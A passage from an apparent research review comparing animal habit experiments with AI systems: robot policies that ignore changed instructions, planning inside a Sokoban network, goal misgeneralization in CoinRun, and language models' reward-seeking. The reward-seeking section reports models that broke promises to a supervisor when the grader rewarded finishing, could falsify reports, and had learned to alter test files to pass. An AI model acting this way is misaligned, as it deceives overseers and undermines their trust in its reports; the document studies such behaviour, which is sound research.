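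Researchers can check whether devaluation has worked in animals by offering them the food. By the last illness session, all of Hu and colleagues' rats had stopped eating the devalued pellets. Gillan and colleagues used a similar check in their coin game, giving people four seconds to collect whichever coins they liked from the screen. Such a check doesn't prove that a person who keeps pressing has a habit, but without one, the simplest explanation is often that they still want the reward.

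### Whether people lack habits or suppress them

Manusky and colleagues' long-trained mice kept pressing the lever in devaluation tests even though they had ten minutes in each, so time pressure cannot explain their behaviour. People usually adjust when they have plenty of time. People may form similar links between stimulus and response but be better at overriding them.

Luque and colleagues, whose work Molinero and colleagues describe, provide the most direct evidence that practice can affect how quickly people respond even when they still choose correctly. After three days of training, people chose correctly when an outcome lost its value. But if they had to answer within half a second, switching away from a well-practised response slowed them more than switching away from a less practised one. With four seconds to answer, the difference disappeared.

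De Wit and colleagues discuss a study in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and healthy people avoided shocks equally flexibly after three trials per signal. After 30 more, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the healthy people. Both groups may have learned the same links between signals and responses, but only the patients may have had trouble overriding them. On this view, the disorder involves weak goal-directed control more than unusually strong habits. That would also fit Banca and colleagues' finding that practised sequences became no more automatic in patients than in other people.

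When Martínez-López and colleagues gave the same people a remapping test and a test of how much switching slowed them, the results of the two tests did not correlate. They should correlate if both reflect a general strength of habit, unless one test is too noisy to detect it. A slow or mistaken answer can also come from remembering an outdated rule, as Köster and colleagues argue, so these results show that old learning interferes, but not that a stimulus triggers the response directly.

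Adams's rats had one action and one food, while the people in Tricomi and colleagues' task and its replications had two keys and two rewards. Rats often remain goal-directed when they have two actions and two rewards, so the results from people don't show that humans are unusually resistant to habits.

Goal-directed control seems to remain available after long practice in both rodents and people. Silencing part of the striatum reveals it in mice, and people often need only a little more time to use it. Only in rodents is there good evidence that practice makes an action insensitive to its outcome, and even there the effect depends on the schedule, the signals and the number of actions. When people must choose between an old response and a new one, the evidence favours the view that they suppress the old one. It is still unclear whether they also suppress an urge to work for something they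 no longer want.

de Wit and colleagues suggest training people on a single action for a single reward while another task occupies them. Varying both the amount of training and the demands of the other task at test would help answer the question. If people suppress their habits, the distraction should make those with long training keep working for the worthless reward, and have less effect on those with short training. If it affects both groups equally, it has probably just made planning harder. Either result would mean little unless the experimenters had first checked that each person no longer wanted the reward.

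## Do robot policies keep acting when the goal changes?

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate a large collection of robot demonstrations. The resulting policy uses the current camera images to produce a short series of movements, then repeats the process with new images. Most of these policies are trained without rewards, so any fixed responses they have must come from imitation.

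Researchers often test robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Good policies complete more than 90% of the tasks. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects have been moved so slightly that the difference is hard to see.

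### Missing objects and new instructions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made larger changes. In one task, the arm had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm picked up the bottle much as before. Moving objects in the Goal suite reduced the success rates of the policies OpenVLA and π0 to zero, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time.

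In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the scene the same and changed the goal. For instance, they told a policy to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where it had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the trials they examined, the arm reached for the original object.

In a similar test, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave policies a new, feasible instruction in a familiar scene and counted how often they completed the old task instead. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the old target from the scene raised average success across three policies from 20% to 40%, so some failures were due to the old target's presence rather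 than a lack of skill.

Fang and colleagues also tested the policy without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98.2% of the Object tasks, compared with 98.4% with instructions. In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, its success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0%. The policy evidently uses the instruction when the task isn't clear from the scene.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found a fault in the published LIBERO-PRO code that affects its scores for new tasks. The code gave policies the old instruction but judged them on the new task. Chen and colleagues corrected this and tested π0.5 and another policy, GR00T N1.7. The table gives the success rate of π0.5 first and that of GR00T second:

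| Suite | No change | Instruction reworded | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% / 94% | 98% / 89% | 47% / 1% | 53% / 51% |
| Object | 99% / 96% | 99% / 98% | 18% / 0% | 11% / 9% |
| Goal | 96% / 94% | 95% / 94% | 34% / 2% | 21% / 10% |
| Long | 92% / 89% | 91% / 88% | 9% / 0% | 17% / 10% |

Both policies handled new wording, where the old movement was still correct, but did much worse when success required a different movement. The new tasks were feasible, since a hand-written program given every object's location completed 90 of 100 trials of the new Object tasks.

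### What the arm does instead

Chen and colleagues then changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials of π0.5 and compared the arm's movements with the demonstrations. In 69% of trials, the arm followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task but sometimes another one from training. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first labeller in 91% of them about whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests.

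The policy was responding to language, at least partly. When several parts of a Goal instruction changed at once, the arm carried out another task from its training in 21 of 30 trials, whereas a policy that ignored the words would have stayed with the original task. Chen and colleagues call the problem "instruction-action binding", meaning that the instruction calls up a familiar kind of trajectory, which the policy then adjusts using vision.

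They separated the two steps in nine of the 381 trials. They kept the instruction the same, swapped the object it named with another one, then moved that other object by 10 cm. Each time, the arm went for the wrong object and followed it to its new position, so it cannot have been replaying a fixed series of movements. Its choice of target was fixed, but it could adapt its movements to reach that target. The default network in Moskovitz and colleagues' maze behaved similarly. It could find its way to the usual corner from any square but ignored the cue to go elsewhere.

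Chen and colleagues also altered the policy's internal state. One part of π0.5 processes the images and the instruction, then passes the resulting state to another part that generates movements. While the arm was doing one task, they replaced this state at every step with the state from the start of another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of 200 trials without the replacement. The same procedure redirected GR00T in 121 of 200 trials.

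The internal state therefore helps determine what the arm pursues, but neither policy completed the other task in any trial. One likely reason is that the inserted state contained a frozen view of the other task's first moment instead of a current view of the scene. The frozen view also makes it unclear how much of the effect came from the instruction. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues kept the image the same and changed only the instruction used to produce the state, for a single step. This also shifted the planned movement towards the new task's demonstrations.

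### Why imitation permits a lookup

Training rewards a policy for matching the demonstrator's movement, whatever method it uses to do so. If errors count by their square, the best prediction of the movement a, given the scene s and the instruction ℓ, is the average E[a | s, ℓ]. When each instruction always goes with one kind of trajectory,

E[a | s, ℓ] ≈ E[a | ℓ]

A policy that looks up the trajectory for each instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that finds the object in the scene.

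Suppose the bowl is on the left in every demonstration of "pick up the bowl". Let −1 stand for reaching left and +1 for reaching right. A policy that always answers this instruction with −1 makes no errors, and neither does one that looks for the bowl. Now put the bowl on the right in a fraction q of the demonstrations. A policy that uses only the instruction can do no better than predict the average, 2q − 1, which gives a mean squared error of

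4q(1 − q)

This is 0.36 if q is 0.1 and rises to 1 if q is 0.5, while the policy that looks for the bowl still makes no errors. (Policies like π0.5 can represent both movements instead of averaging them, but without using the scene they would have to choose between them at random.)

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because they leave q at zero. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the number of demonstrations, success with swapped objects and new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that stored responses are enough when an agent faces few distinct situations.

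A policy can also use the scene to select a learned behaviour. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without any instructions completed 44.6% of trials across 24 humanoid-robot tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. Policies seem to differ in whether they rely on the scene or the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, gave six policies a new instruction in a familiar scene. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to where that scene's original target belonged. The other three, including π0.5, usually went to where the newly requested object had been in training. This difference may explain why some researchers concluded that policies ignore language and others that language selects the behaviour.

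#### Knowledge that does not control the arm

A policy that goes to the wrong place may still have located the right object. Zhang and colleagues found that when they moved an object, the part of π0.5 that processes the object's name focused on the new position, even though the arm usually went to the old one. They found no such shift in π0, which made the same mistake.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. It can influence how the network processes the image, which helps it locate the named object, or it can act directly on the part that generates movements. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in 200 trials in which the objects had been moved. With both routes open, the arm reached for the correct object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places,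 the arm still reached the correct object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

Manusky and colleagues saw a similar effect when they silenced the dorsolateral striatum in mice. In both cases, disabling one pathway revealed knowledge that had not been controlling behaviour. However, π0.5 recovered only partially, and blocking either route in π0 never led the arm to the moved object. The two policies' similar failures had different causes.

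#### A change of instruction during the task

In the tests so far, the policy had the new instruction from the start. Yardımcı (2026), in *Heed*, changed the instruction after the arm had begun to move, when 40% or 70% of the usual time for the first task had passed. Each policy had 2,160 trials:

| Outcome | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the new task | 4% | 1% |
| Completed only the old task | 61% | 29% |
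| Completed neither | 34% | 70% |

GR00T mostly persisted with the old task, but π0.5 more often failed at both tasks, which is weaker evidence of a fixed response. GR00T completed only the new task in 34% of trials when the change came after 10% of the usual time, but in fewer than 5% when it came at 25% or later.

The training data may also explain this. Once the arm is moving toward the bowl, the image shows which task is under way, so the instruction no longer helps the policy predict the demonstrator's next movement. Yardımcı describes a system called Wormhole that adds demonstrations in which the goal changes partway through. When the goal switched late, training on these demonstrations raised π0.5's success rate from about 1% to between 85% and 92%.

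### Demonstrations that make the scene matter

Chen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the position of objects. They mirrored the training scenes, left the instructions unchanged and replayed the demonstrations with mirrored movements, keeping only the successful replays. The same instructions then required different movements in different scenes. They also trained the policy on each original and its mirrored counterpart together, so that both contributed to the same network update.

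Average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%, and success on new tasks rose from 21% to 28%. In the 381 earlier tests, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 47% of trials with the new training and 69% without it, although training also adjusted different parts of the network in the two versions.

The scenes have to look different as well as require different movements. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. In an early trial of this method, success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the policy could no longer rely on the instruction and couldn't easily tell the scenes apart.

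They then tested the remedy on a real robot arm, training each policy on 400 demonstrations. The first policy's demonstrations all used one layout, while the others' were spread over four. With objects in positions absent from all the training data, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials (8%). Training on varied layouts raised this to 30, and training on matched pairs raised it to 35 (88%). Success in the original layout fell slightly, from 40 of 40 to 37.

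In the Spatial suite, retraining helped the policy follow instructions that named a new destination, but not those that named a new object. When the destination changed, the original policy still put the bowl in the old place in 29 of 30 trials, and the retrained policy did so in only 3. When the object changed, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data had named the same bowl, so the policy had never needed to use that word. Retraining seems to teach particular distinctions rather than a general readiness to change goals.

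### How far this resembles a habit

These policies give a learned response in circumstances where it no longer serves the task, and in that sense the response is fixed. But they learned it by imitation, so neither Thorndike's law of effect nor a cached value can explain it. Imitation is closer to learning by repetition. In the simple policy-gradient rule that Turner's argument concerns, setting the reward to 1 and letting a be the demonstrator's action gives

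h ← h + α(a − p)

Training a robot policy on demonstrations strengthens whatever the demonstrator did, much as Miller and colleagues' rule strengthens whatever the animal did. The resemblance is loose because a robot policy learns from someone else's choices and π0.5 uses a more complicated rule.

Changing the instruction also differs from devaluing an outcome, because a new instruction changes the cue, whereas in a devaluation test the cue stays the same and the food loses its value. The policies have no separate input for an outcome's value, and nobody has shown that they wanted the old outcome. Swapping the objects is closer to the remapping tests in people, where the goal stays the same and the correct response changes. The studies did not follow a policy that was flexible early in training and became inflexible with practice, so they provide no counterpart to overtraining in rats.

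### Whether adding reward removes the effect

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train robot policies further. Chen and colleagues did this with π0.5, rewarding success on the original tasks. In a single run of 40 rounds, success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but success with swapped objects and new tasks changed by no more than four percentage points. Fei and colleagues had earlier tested RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with added reinforcement learning. Changing the object layout reduced its success from 97.5% to 76.5%, about the same drop as for OpenVLA-OFT itself (97.1% to 77.1%). Neither result is surprising, since a policy that only looks up learned responses can earn full reward as long as the tasks stay the same.

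Training with reward does seem to help policies handle unfamiliar conditions more generally. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced an earlier result in which policies trained by reward succeeded in about 75% of tests under unfamiliar conditions, compared with about 55% for policies trained by imitation. However, these averages do not separate changes that require a different movement from changes that don't.

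Rewarding a policy for the new tasks themselves also works, if it sometimes succeeds at them. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, trained π0.5 on new tasks from LIBERO-PRO. The standard method compares several attempts at a task, so the policy learns nothing when they all fail. Xu and colleagues had a second model describe what a failed attempt had achieved. If the robot had put the tape in the bowl instead of the green container, the attempt could count as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". This matched the standard method's final performance with about a fifth as many attempts. On a real robot, it raised success at a new task from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the standard method. The researchers tested the policies on tasks the policies had practised, so the results show that new learning can replace old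 responses but leave open whether a policy will adjust to a goal it has never practised.

Another approach puts a separate planner in charge of the policy. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports tests with swapped objects and new tasks, in which a robot policy working alone succeeded in 50.0% of trials. With an untrained planner directing it, the policy succeeded in only 18.1%. Training the planner to imitate a stronger one raised success to 65.1%, and reinforcement learning added another 5.9 points, so most of the gain came from imitation.

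Yardımcı has proposed a more direct test, which would change the instruction during training and reward only the task in the current instruction, so a policy would earn nothing for completing the old task. Yardımcı has measured how policies behave before this training but has not yet reported the reward's effect on their behaviour.

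## Does training by reward produce planning instead?

Most of the robot policies were trained to copy demonstrations, which does little to encourage a network to look ahead if the right movement is always the familiar one. Trial and error can encourage it more, especially in a task where a hasty move can ruin the attempt. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

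Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned Sokoban from 250 million moves. It had three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight grid, and it updated these numbers three times before each move. Its designers had given it no model of the game and no search procedure, which is what "model-free" means in the paper's title. Theories of habit use the same word for choosing without looking ahead, but a network built without a model may still learn to look ahead.

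### Finding a plan inside the network

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They searched for such sequences with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen.

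If g stands for the 32 numbers that a layer holds for a square, the probe gives each of the five possible answers k a score

w_k · g

and picks the highest. The weights w_k come from training on 3,000 games. A probe has only 160 of them, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. On 1,000 games with different levels, the probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network's activity contained information about moves it had not yet made.

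When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once over the first few moves of a game, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network dropped a route that turned out to be blocked, or reassigned a box to another target. The researchers also made the player stand still for five steps at the start, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The plan became more accurate during the wait, though nothing on the board had changed.

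The network also formed plans on boards unlike any in training, where memorised solutions would have been little help. Some of these boards had extra boxes, and some had walls that appeared or vanished during play.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the activity to see whether the moves would follow. To make the network treat a square as having answer k, they added the probe's own weights to the square's activity:

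g ← g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. Their edits marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the first step towards the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with randomly generated weights.

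| Layer edited | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The success of the random edits varied widely from one set of weights to the next, so the smaller differences are less certain. In the third layer, however, edits using the probe weights clearly worked better than random edits for both kinds of route. After an edit, the probes typically showed a new plan along the long way, which suggests that the network had changed its plan and was following the new one.

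The plans also appeared at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. They measured how well the probes could read each copy's plans, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved if it first stood still for five steps. Copies with more readable plans gained more from the wait. Two abilities that both improve with training will tend to be correlated anyway, but the network began to solve more levels with the extra time at about the same point in training as it became able to use that time to improve its plans.

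This supports Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that networks able to store intermediate results would be more likely to plan. It also shows that training by reward can do more than attach responses to situations.

#### Stored responses beside the search

The benefit from waiting also shows that the network often moves before its plan is ready. On levels it solves only after a pause, it would have made some early moves with a poor plan or none if it hadn't paused. Those moves might follow the unfinished plan, or they might be learned responses to how the board looks. Almost half of the box-route edits in the first layer failed, which might have either of the same two explanations, or the edits might have been too crude to install a usable plan.

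Researchers could test this by marking every square as "never" and watching what the network does. If it still pushed boxes sensibly, something other than the plan would have to be guiding it. Manusky and colleagues did the reverse in mice, silencing the region that supports habits and leaving planning in place.

The search is a learned routine that the network runs on every board for the same goal, getting boxes onto targets. The network can change its route, but it has never had to change that goal. An agent of this kind could be perfectly flexible about how it moves the boxes and still have no way to stop pursuing the goal.

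#### Chess, foraging and other networks

Evidence from other networks is more limited. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different architecture that played Sokoban, and in one with the original architecture that played a small version of Pac-Man. They also cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, which found that a chess network looks ahead to later moves but did not investigate whether it plans more broadly. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained networks with memory but no built-in planner to find food and survive in simulated arenas. These networks developed what the researchers call implicit future planning, along with a memory for where food grows.

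All of these tasks reward looking ahead. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment, and many environments can be mastered without planning.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few of them.

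The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so they did not ignore it completely.

In CoinRun, running right is simpler than looking for a coin, and it earned just as much reward during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a theoretical paper from 2026, predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. In a small grid world, regret did fall in sharp steps as the policy became more complex. A CoinRun agent that always runs right and survives has no regret left to reduce, so there is no reason to expect further training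 to make its policy more complex.

#### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin in the test, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further. With 2% of levels randomized, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of its reward during training, so even a weak incentive was enough to change what agents learned.

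*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agents in this version then collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where they had never seen one.

A second game required more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese, but the agents still went to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

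The levels and mazes were already new each time, but this variety was not enough because the agents needed cases in which the old rule failed. Chen and colleagues' mirrored demonstrations helped robot policies by supplying such cases.

#### A fixed response or a wrong goal

The CoinRun agent might be following triggered responses, such as "run right" and "jump when something is in the way". Or it might have the far end of the level as its goal and choose whatever gets it there. Both would look the same in most levels, because the way to the end nearly always leads right.

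The maze is better evidence of a goal. A route to the top right corner often leads down or left first, and the agents found their way through mazes they had never seen. But a network could also have learned which turn to take from the walls around the agent, without comparing whole routes.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates help train the actor, but the actor doesn't need them to play. In 950 game images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The critic had apparently associated value with the location rather than the coin.

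The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor kept making the response that training had strengthened, and the critic's estimate of that response's value did not affect what it did. In the terms used for animals, this resembles a classic stimulus-response habit more than behaviour driven by a cached value.

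Another experiment produced something closer to a misplaced value. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed this ratio, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes they tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many they were carrying.

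Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling a wrong goal from mere incompetence. It asks which of two explanations makes the agent's path τ more probable. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and averages over the rewards it might be pursuing:

P(τ | agent) = Σ_R P(τ | R) P(R)

The other averages in the same way over "devices", meaning policies with no goal. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that always went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

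This captures the sense in which the maze agent is competent, but not how it chooses its moves, because a table listing the best move for every square would also count as an agent. The researchers did not apply it to CoinRun, where the calculation would be impractical, and they say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate a learned search.

### Changing what the reward is worth

None of these experiments is a devaluation test. Moving the coin changes the reward's location but not its value, and in Sokoban the goal never changed.

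An ordinary game-playing network would fail a devaluation test simply because its only input is the screen. If the designers changed the coin's reward from 10 to −10 and switched learning off, the screen would look the same and the network would play exactly as before. A rat, by contrast, can feel ill, and its brain can detect whether it is hungry or full. Han and colleagues addressed this problem by giving their robot an image of its new goal.

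A fairer test would let the network learn about the coin outside the levels. After training on full levels, it could spend time in empty rooms where it loses 10 points for touching a coin. The experimenter would then switch learning off and return it to the levels. Control networks would instead lose points for touching a different object, to show how much the extra training itself disrupts play. If a network avoided coins in the empty rooms but still ran to them in the levels, it would be behaving like Adams's long-trained rats. Comparing networks with short and long training would show whether practice makes this more likely.

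### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Something like this test is easier to run on language models, because they can learn new facts from text. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used fictional documents to change what models believed about the programs that grade them. They were measuring reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

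Seeking reward differs from exploiting a flaw in the reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing boat that earned points by spinning around, which its designers hadn't intended. It had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't seeking reward in this sense. A model that considers faking a test result, then decides against it because the grader would notice, is seeking reward even though it behaves well.

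#### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The team first used style choices in computer code, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. The documents included invented memos, news articles and style guides, about 4,600 for each party's preference. They described what the grader and users liked but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

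Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks. The basic measure is the difference

P(double quotes | grader prefers double, users single) − P(double quotes | grader prefers single, users double)

A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers mostly compared log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], because a model that already uses double quotes 98% of the time can increase that rate by at most 2 percentage points.

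The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials, they described only one party, and models seemed to infer that everyone else wanted the same things. A model that adopted the grader's taste might therefore have been trying to please the user.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that its training had not fully worked.

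#### One model at four stages of training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of a single reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. They made 36 retrained copies at each stage, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between the other parties changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

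A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

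In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A task in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern.

The late model's promise-breaking was not a fixed response triggered by the task, because documents about the grader cut it from 87% to 9%. As in a devaluation test, the researchers intervened outside the task and then observed the model's behaviour. The intervention was closer to contingency degradation, though, because the documents changed the model's belief about which action earned approval without changing its interest in approval.

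More training therefore made this behaviour more sensitive to its expected consequences, whereas long training on one lever can make a rat's behaviour less so. The increase in sensitivity fits Alexander's account of reflexes and planners. The early model's behaviour could still change, though. Both sets of documents made it break far fewer promises than before, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

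The researchers considered whether later models absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the results well. Some support comes from the internal activity of another model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found activity related to grading that grew during training, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

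#### Narrow training with a general effect

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a loophole. The models had learned to pass by altering the files that tested their work. In a test of one coding style, Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Its version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

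The fictional documents never mentioned altering test files, so a learned rule for doing that would not explain why the models gave more weight to quotation marks or loops. Training on a fairly narrow set of tasks had apparently produced a broader sensitivity to the grader, at least in one of the two models, although all the tests involved writing code.

#### A failed replication

The o3 results come from one training run, and a first attempt to reproduce them elsewhere failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no increase in reward-seeking in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have increased reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked well on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents many times, and warn that a null result on a new model would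 be hard to interpret.

### Whether variety was the cause

Højmark and colleagues expect models to discover reward-seeking because it works in many environments. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation. They compared earlier and later stages of one training run without varying the range of tasks, so the later model had more training of every kind.

*Physics of RL*, an essay, presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if training is diverse enough. The boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line when starting frequency and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency requires diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor.

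The policy-gradient rule that Turner's argument concerns gives a boundary of this kind. Suppose there are K environments, and in each one an agent can fail, use a trick that works only there, or use a general strategy that works everywhere. Either kind of success earns 1. On average, the rule strengthens a successful option in proportion to how often the agent already uses it. The general strategy can gain from every episode, but each trick can gain only from the one episode in K that takes place in its own environment. The general strategy therefore grows faster if

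K × P(general strategy) > P(trick)

If the agent starts out using the right trick 1% of the time and the general strategy 0.01% of the time, neither has an advantage when there are 100 environments. The tricks have the advantage with 10 environments, and the general strategy has it with 1,000. Whichever has the advantage then gains further, because the agent uses it more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" behaviour, which makes a model's habits before reinforcement learning important.

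The calculation assumes that practice in one environment fully strengthens the strategy in all the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes the same point, that reward-seeking has the advantage only if its transfer between environments outweighs the ease of learning local skills. Another notes that arithmetic also transfers well, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Training in varied environments might equally favour planning, or reading instructions carefully.

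*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) studies more generally how training changes a model's traits. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The researchers report that the framework held up in several training set-ups. This is encouraging for the method, but it would not by itself establish that variety replaces specific responses with general ones, because the framework can correctly account for changes in a trait in either direction.

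The coin and cheese experiments varied the training itself, which made the agents' behaviour more general. But instead of running right, the agents in the coin experiment learned to go to the coin, which is still a specific aim and may still be a triggered response. Højmark and colleagues point out that more variety of this kind would not necessarily remove reward-seeking either, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well in every new environment.

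## Do language-model agents repeat actions that no longer serve the task?

A language-model agent reads a record of the task so far, writes a command such as a search or a file edit, reads the result and writes the next command. It can repeat a useless action for two different reasons. The text it reads, called the context, may already contain the action, and language models tend to continue the patterns in a text. Or training may have strengthened the action, so that the tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

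*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) uses a "fresh start", a new conversation with nothing carried over, to distinguish tendencies that depend on the context from those in the weights. Only tendencies in the weights remain after a fresh start. Notes that an agent saves and rereads count as context, so the experimenter has to remove them. A rat's habit lasts from one session to the next, so its closest counterpart is a tendency in the weights.

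### Copying an action that appears often

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied repetition in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The models played a text version of a slot-machine game with ten buttons that paid different amounts on average. To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers wrote histories of random presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and its choices became more certain the more often a button appeared. The largest, with 27 billion, chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time.

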